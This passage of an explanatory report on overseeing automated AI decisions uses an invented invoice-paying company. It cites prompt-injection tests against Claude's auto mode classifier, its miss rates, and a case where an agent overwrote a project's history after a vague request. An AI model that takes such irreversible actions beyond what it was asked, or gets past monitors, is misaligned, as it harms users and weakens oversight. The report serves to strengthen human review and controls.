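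A test by the company Trajectory Labs provides little evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, because attacks almost never succeeded even without safeguards. The company ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without the classifier or other safeguards, the average success rate was still only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models.

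Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier initially missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved it, it missed 7%, but Anthropic had seen some of the attacks while making the improvements.

The case for keeping human approval is strongest where the reviewer has information that the classifier lacks. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the 52 real actions, the classifier detected the risk but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, which did not clearly permit it to overwrite the project's history. A colleague who knows the project could judge the user's intention more easily.

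The 17% miss rate is based on so few actions that the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. But the company wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised people to personally review important changes to live systems.

The two arguments concern different reviewers. A classifier that stops 89% of dangerous commands is much better than a person who stops 14%, but probably worse than an expert who spends half an hour on each command. The invented company could use automated checks for routine payments and human reviewers for changes of bank details, where it has time for a half-hour review. For invoices that fall between these two categories, the choice between automated and human review depends on how many errors the company's own clerks catch.

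### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

To measure how well clerks catch errors, the company places recommendations it knows are wrong among the real ones. The best test cases are forged invoices that fooled the model in attack tests, since these are the errors clerks have to catch. The payment system must block the test invoices even if a clerk approves them.

Suppose the clerks catch 60 of 100 seeded errors. The estimated catch rate is 60%, and its approximate 95% interval is

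c ± 1.96 × √(c × (1 − c) ÷ n)

where c is the measured rate and n the number of seeded errors. The margin is 9.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between about 50% and 70%. Halving the margin would take four times as many seeded errors. If the clerks catch 70 of 100 in the next test, the improvement may be chance, because the margin for the difference between the two tests is about 13 points.

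An average can also hide large differences between clerks. If four clerks each receive 25 of the errors and catch 23, 20, 12 and 5, together they catch 60 of 100. An error that reaches the last clerk has only about a 20% chance of being caught, although 25 errors are too few to estimate any one clerk's rate precisely.

The test can make clerks review more carefully than usual. In an ordinary month, perhaps one of the 3,000 recommendations they review is a wrong recommendation to pay. If the company added 100 seeded errors in one month, the clerks would notice the increase and become more vigilant. Adding ten a month would be more realistic, but it would take ten months to reach 100. Even then, the clerks would see more errors than usual, so the measured rate at which they catch them may be too high. The extra vigilance is a benefit and a reason to continue the tests after the company has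 its estimate.

The company should spread the seeded errors over the day, including the last hour. It also has to count the genuine invoices that clerks refuse, because a clerk could catch every forgery by refusing every invoice.

Asking the clerks how carefully they check can't replace measuring how many seeded errors they catch. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study that found a gap between how programmers said they would review AI-written code and how they did. The clerks should know that the company seeds errors, but not when. If it punishes individuals for misses, they may refuse doubtful invoices just to protect themselves. A low catch rate is more often a reason to change the screen, the workload or the questions than to punish a clerk.

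### A test of whether the review is real

A company might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, by having an employee confirm every output. In *Better decision-making with AI*, which announced its final guidance in July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) says that human intervention must contribute meaningfully to the decision and not be merely symbolic.

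According to a summary of the final text in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out, and need a manageable workload and real authority to overrule the algorithm. The March draft gives the example of an algorithm that marks a warehouse worker as underperforming because he clocked in late, when a reviewer would quickly see that he had a dentist's appointment. A reviewer who sees only the algorithm's score could not correct the mistake.

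The draft warns that people tend to hold on to whatever they see first, so a label such as "potential fraudster" can influence everything that follows. It suggests giving reviewers some cases without the algorithm's output and adding random cases that the algorithm did not select. It also recommends seeding errors, which it calls "mystery shopping", where the organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether reviewers notice.

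The authority did not intend the draft as a checklist, and it sets no minimum catch rate or review time. The table lists some of the draft's questions and adds evidence that a company could collect to answer them.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the reviewer have information that the system lacks? | Records on the reviewer's screen that did not pass through the model |
| Is there enough time? | The measured time for a full check, compared with the daily workload |
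| Can the reviewer overrule the system? | A test case in which a refusal actually stops the decision |
| Is it safe to do so? | Equal effort for accepting and refusing, and no penalty for reasonable mistakes |
| Does the reviewer overrule it when necessary? | The share of seeded errors caught, and the override rate compared with audited errors |

The authority's fine against Uber, which is under appeal, concerned decisions made with no human review, so it doesn't settle how much review is enough. The rule may also change. According to PPC Land, the European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as a set of conditions under which companies may automate decisions.

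Article 22 doesn't cover most supplier invoices, but the authority's questions are still useful for reviewing them, because a clerk who lacks the time or power to refuse an invoice won't stop a fraudulent one.

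## Detecting, stopping and reversing wrong decisions

Some wrong payments will go out, because even clerks who catch 90% of wrong recommendations let the rest through, and nobody reviews the invented company's small invoices. The loss then depends on how many more wrong payments follow before somebody notices (n in the loss formula) and how much of the money the company recovers (r).

There is no established method for monitoring deployed AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary were only beginning to form, and that nobody had settled how often to monitor. The thresholds for the invented company are therefore illustrative, like its other figures.

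### Signals to watch

| Signal | What it may show | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs or outputs shift, such as more invoices just under €2,000 | Distribution shift, or an attacker testing the system | A new supplier or seasonal orders |
| Overrides fall towards zero | Clerks have stopped checking | The model has improved |
| Reviews get shorter | Clerks have stopped checking | Simpler invoices or a better screen |
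| More appeals succeed | The system wrongly refuses people or suppliers | More people know that they can appeal |
| Payments cluster on one supplier or account | An attacker is repeating a trick that worked | One order delivered in several parts |

Companies monitor a model's inputs partly because they learn the correct answers late or never. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that correct answers are often expensive to obtain after launch, and that many methods for detecting shifts in the inputs raise false alarms over harmless ones. These methods can also miss an attack, since 20 forged invoices that resemble ordinary ones barely change the averages across 10,000 invoices.

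A count of human approvals can hide a decline in checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that at one company, the share of proposed code changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%, so these approvals grew from roughly 56% to 70% of all human reviews.

Review time is useful only if it measures the time spent reviewing, not the time since submission. In Yu and colleagues' study of code reviewers, the median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers approved more and asked for fewer changes. The submissions may have waited longer in a queue. It is better to track which evidence a reviewer opened. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that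 exposed the error, and it had looked up no such line in any of the 16 reviews that missed the error.

Clusters of cases that share details are probably the most useful signal of an attack, because a thief needs an account to receive the money and tends to reuse a forgery that worked. Ordinary software can list every account that receives payments for more than one supplier, and every new supplier that shares a telephone number with another.

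### What a random sample finds

The company can also check a random sample of completed payments. If a share q of all decisions is wrong and someone checks m of them, the chance of finding at least one wrong decision is

1 − (1 − q)^m

If 1% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one wrong decision. A 95% chance requires checking 299 decisions. At six minutes per check, this takes 30 hours and costs the company €1,200.

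Attacks are usually rarer than that. If an attack touches 20 of the month's 10,000 invoices, the same 299 checks have only about a 45% chance of finding at least one of them. A 95% chance would take about 1,400 checks and cost €5,600. These figures apply only if the checker recognises every forgery. If he recognises 60% of them, the chance with 299 checks falls to about 30%.

Finding no errors in a sample therefore does little to rule out a small attack. If 299 random checks find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, but that could still mean almost 100 wrong payments a month. The error rate could be higher if the cases resemble one another. *Counting the Bandages* calculates from 140 error-free briefs that the error rate is below 2.1% at 95% confidence, but cautions that this limit is optimistic because the briefs came from only 20 sets of source material. If all briefs from one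 set were right or wrong together, there would be only 20 independent checks, and the limit would be about 14%.

The company is more likely to find a forgery with the same number of checks if it checks risky payments more often. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 invoices come from new suppliers, name a recently changed account or fall just below €2,000, and these include 8 of the 20 forgeries. If the company spends 200 of its 299 checks on this group and 99 on the rest, the chance of finding at least one forgery rises from 45% to about 97%. It should keep the 99 checks on other invoices because an attacker may learn what counts as risky and avoid it.

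A weighted sample needs a correction before it can give an overall error rate. Each of the 200 checks in the risky group represents three invoices, while each of the other 99 represents about 95. If the checks find three errors in the risky group and none elsewhere, the estimate is nine wrong payments in 10,000, or 0.09%. Without the correction, three errors in 299 checks would give a rate of about 1%.

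### Delaying payment

If a company checks invoices after paying them, the money may be gone by the time it finds a forgery. If it approves invoices on arrival but releases the money later, it can cancel a wrong payment in between at almost no cost.

Suppose a fraudster sends one forged invoice of €1,900 every working day, and the company discovers the fraud on the tenth day. If the company pays each invoice the day it arrives, it has paid €19,000 by then. If it holds each payment for ten working days, all the money is still in its account.

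The delay helps only if somebody checks during it. The company can draw its sample from waiting payments, and write to the supplier's old contact address whenever an account has changed. A complaint from the real supplier would usually come too late, since suppliers rarely ask about an invoice before it is due. The company would lose early-payment discounts if it held every payment, so it might hold only those to new or recently changed accounts.

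### Setting an automatic stop

A person watching a screen is a poor substitute for an automatic stop. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control rooms, cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened. Bainbridge concluded that an alarm has to monitor for problems instead, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails.

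To set a stop, the company first measures how the signal varies in ordinary months. The invented company's suppliers change their bank details 40 times a month, or twice per working day on average. If the changes are independent, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events, gives the number of false stops. The last column gives the chance of a stop on a day when an attacker adds four false changes to the ordinary ones.

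| Stop if changes in one day exceed | False stops a year | Chance of stopping the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 59% |
| 8 | One in about 18 years | 5% |

Real changes also come in groups, for example when two banks merge, so the company should test each limit on its past records.

The right limit depends on what a false stop costs. If a stop sends the day's 350 small invoices to clerks, the extra work takes 35 hours and costs €1,400. A limit of three would cost about €42,000 a year more than a limit of five. Each false change can cost up to €32,000, so four could cost €128,000. If the stop prevented the whole loss, the limit of three would save an average of about €52,000 per attack. It would pay for itself only if the company expected at least four such attacks in five years.

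A narrower stop reduces the harm of a false alarm. If the payment system holds only payments to the accounts that changed that day, a false alarm delays a few invoices and requires a few phone calls. The company can then use the stricter limit and keep the wider stop for stronger evidence, such as a confirmed forgery.

False alarms also add up across signals. If the company watches 20 independent signals and each gives a false alarm on 1% of days, the company will get at least one false alarm on 18% of days. Staff who get false alarms that often may start to ignore all alarms. An attacker can also set off alarms to delay payments or to make the company raise its limits.

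#### Watching the error rate continuously

If the company tests every day whether its error rate has risen, it will eventually get a false alarm by chance. Because alarms can trigger costly measures, *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) controls false alarms with a method called testing by betting.

In a simple version, the company accepts an error rate of 1% and wants to detect a rise to 5%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and checks randomly chosen decisions, multiplying the stake by 95/99 for each right decision and by 5 for each wrong one. It raises the alarm if the stake reaches 20. While the true error rate is 1% or less, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 20, however long the company keeps checking. Two errors in the first five checks bring the stake to about 22 and raise the alarm.

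The company also has to choose the period over which it measures errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the average error since monitoring began, which reacts slowly to a late attack. Suppose 100 of the first 100,000 decisions were wrong, and then 40 of the 10,000 made in the latest month. The overall error rate rises only from 0.10% to 0.13%, although the latest month's rate is 0.40%. The company should therefore track the latest month separately.

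### Reversing decisions

When the company finds one forged invoice, it has to find any others. For each payment, the log should contain the document as it arrived, the data the model extracted, the versions of the model and its instructions, the recommendation, the result of each automatic check, the person who approved it, and the bank's transaction number. An employee can then search for every payment that went to the same account, came from an invoice with the same hidden sentence, or was processed by a faulty model version. If the log contained only "approved" and a date, clerks would have to reopen thousands of invoices. The agent should not have permission to edit or delete the log.

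The supplier register should keep the old values of every entry, so that a clerk can reverse a single change and list the payments that relied on it. Restoring last week's complete backup would remove a false account number, but it would also undo every correct change made since then. The bank may recover some of the money paid to a false account, so the company should have the bank's emergency contact ready and call before finishing its own investigation.

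The company also has to remove the forged invoices from its data before it retrains the model.

#### Notice and appeal

People can challenge a decision only if they know about it. A rejected job applicant or a driver whose account is blocked needs to know that the company used software to make the decision, the main reason for the decision, how to contest it and the deadline for doing so. The person who hears the appeal needs the authority to change the result and should not have made the original decision.

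The success rate of appeals does not measure a system's error rate, because it covers only the decisions that people appealed. Suppose a system refuses 100 people, 10 of them wrongly, and only two of those 10 appeal. If both win, the success rate of appeals is 100% and 2% of refusals are reversed, but 10% of refusals were wrong. When an appeal succeeds, the company should look for the same mistake among people who did not appeal. It should also remedy the effects of the wrong decision, such as a driver's lost income.

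A criminal whose forged invoice the company has paid will not appeal, so the company still needs to sample its approvals.

### Going back to manual work

When a company stops its AI system, people have to do the system's work. The invented company receives 500 invoices a day, but its clerks have 15 hours a day for reviews, enough for 150 invoices at six minutes each. A five-day stop would leave 1,750 invoices waiting. The company can pay the most urgent ones first and leave the rest until they are nearly due, but it should decide the order before a stop happens.

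The clerks also need to remember how to do the work themselves. Bainbridge argued that people lose skills they do not use, and that they learn how a process behaves only by working with it and seeing the results. An operator who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again, yet he has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. She also suspected that the automated plants of her time were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

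#### Evidence from medicine and accounting

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for growths that may become cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight such growths. The researchers compared examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

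The study did not assign doctors to AI at random, so something else may have caused the drop. Zhou notes that the patients differed between the periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives a detection rate of 25.3% for the examinations with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%, so workload or differences between patients may explain part of the change.

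van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may reasonably move their attention to other tasks when a tool takes one over. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with their letter, Budzyń and colleagues described their own work as hypothesis-generating.

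A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. However, three of the seven less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and the results don't rule out a drop of about five percentage points for the experienced group.

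Evidence from accounting is closer to the invented company, though it comes from case studies. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how growing reliance on automation made staff and the organisation complacent, and how workers and managers may both fail to acknowledge the resulting loss of skill. In an interview for Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, Rinta-Kahila said that when an accounting company stopped using its software for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, its accountants could not do the task without it. This caused major problems for clients.

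The medical studies do not show how fast people lose skills, but a company can measure this in its own staff. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. The invented company could have each clerk process invoices from scratch for half a day a month, including some with planted errors. If the clerks take 12 minutes per invoice instead of six, the company can process only half as many invoices as planned while the AI is stopped.

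### Owners, suppliers and insurers

Each automated decision process needs one named owner who is accountable for the whole loss, whether the model or the clerks made the mistake. The owner sets the limits, receives the test results and decides when to restart the process after a stop.

Someone on duty must also be able to stop the process without asking permission. Suppose that holding all payments for a day costs €2,000 in lost discounts. In the earlier example with the brittle model and inattentive clerks, the attack cost €206,400 over 20 working days, or about €10,300 a day. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above roughly one in five. A clerk who has to be certain first, or who fears blame for a false alarm, will stop too late.

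#### What the supplier must do

A company that buys its system depends on the supplier for information. The supplier should announce changes to the model's instructions and safeguards as well as to the model itself, and the contract should let the company keep the old version until it has repeated its tests. If the supplier discovers an attack or a serious flaw, it should tell the company within a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, even before it knows the cause. A supplier may reasonably keep the details of an unrepaired flaw secret, but it can tell customers which function to switch off. The company also needs access to the logs, even after the contract ends.

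#### Insurance in 2026

Insurance may not cover the losses that remain. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them. Under the first, general liability policies do not cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to cover for products and completed work. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties, which also excludes a failure to identify AI content from a third party.

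In July, nobody knew how many insurers would adopt the exclusions, and no leading court case had tested them. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a broad definition of generative AI that covers learning systems able to create "content or responses". An insurer might argue that a model that only answers "pay" or "refuse" also creates a response.

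General liability insurance mainly covers claims by others, so it would not normally pay for the company's own loss from a forged invoice. According to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), other policies, such as cyber or property insurance, may cover some losses involving AI. The company should ask its insurer in writing whether its crime or cyber policy pays when a forgery deceives only software and not an employee. If not, its payment limits have to be low enough that it can bear the possible loss.

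### What the frameworks ask for

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which is being revised, lists outcomes that cover most of this work. Under the framework, a company should document who is responsible, monitor systems in use, and have ways to override or deactivate a system that does not perform as intended. It should also let people report problems and appeal, plan for failures in suppliers' systems, tell affected people about incidents, and follow a recovery process. Regular assessments should involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not develop the system.

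The outcomes don't set numerical limits. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a summary of NIST's suggested actions, mentions protocols and metrics for deciding when to bypass or deactivate a system, but the company still has to choose the limit at which payments stop.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation governs its use of AI. The requirements include risk and impact assessments, monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and the correction of failures. The standard's list of controls also covers event logs, incident communication and suppliers. An outside body can certify that a company meets the standard, which is not possible with NIST's framework.

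Conforming to either document does not show that a company's controls work, because neither sets a minimum share of wrong recommendations that reviewers must catch. The invented company could have a documented review procedure, trained clerks and an annual audit while its clerks catch 14% of wrong recommendations. Auditors therefore have to test the controls as well as read the procedures. They also have to choose the test cases themselves and report to someone other than the owner of the process.

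### A one-page test for an auditor

| Ask the company to | Accept | Do not accept |
|---|---|---|
| Name the owner of each automated decision | One person who knows the latest test results and the possible loss | A committee or "the IT department" |
| Trace 20 decisions that the auditor picks | The original input, model version, recommendation, checks and approver for all 20 | A log of final decisions only |
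| Show how easily attacks fool the model | Counts of scenarios, attempts and successes for the current version in this workflow | The supplier's average accuracy |
| Show how many wrong outputs reviewers catch | Results for seeded errors, with the number of errors and of false refusals | The number of reviews completed |
| Exceed an authority limit in a test copy | The payment system blocks the action | An instruction that tells the model not to do it |
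| Set off an automatic stop without warning | Payments stop, and the company knows how many went out first | A written stop procedure |
| Show every alarm from the past year | A recorded cause and response for each, or proof that a silent alarm still works | "We had no incidents" |
| Have the person on duty stop the process | It stops without a call to a manager | A right to recommend a stop |
| Reverse one false change of bank details | The old entry restored and every affected payment listed | A backup that nobody has tried to restore |
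| Show what followed the last successful appeal | A corrected decision and a search for similar cases | An apology to one person |
| Work for half a day without the AI | Measured speed and catch rate, and a plan for the backlog | Staff who say they could manage |
| Show the supplier's last notice of a model change | The notice and the tests repeated before the change took effect | A contract clause that nobody has used |
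| Show what insurance covers | The insurer's written answer on losses caused by AI decisions | An assumption that the general policy applies |
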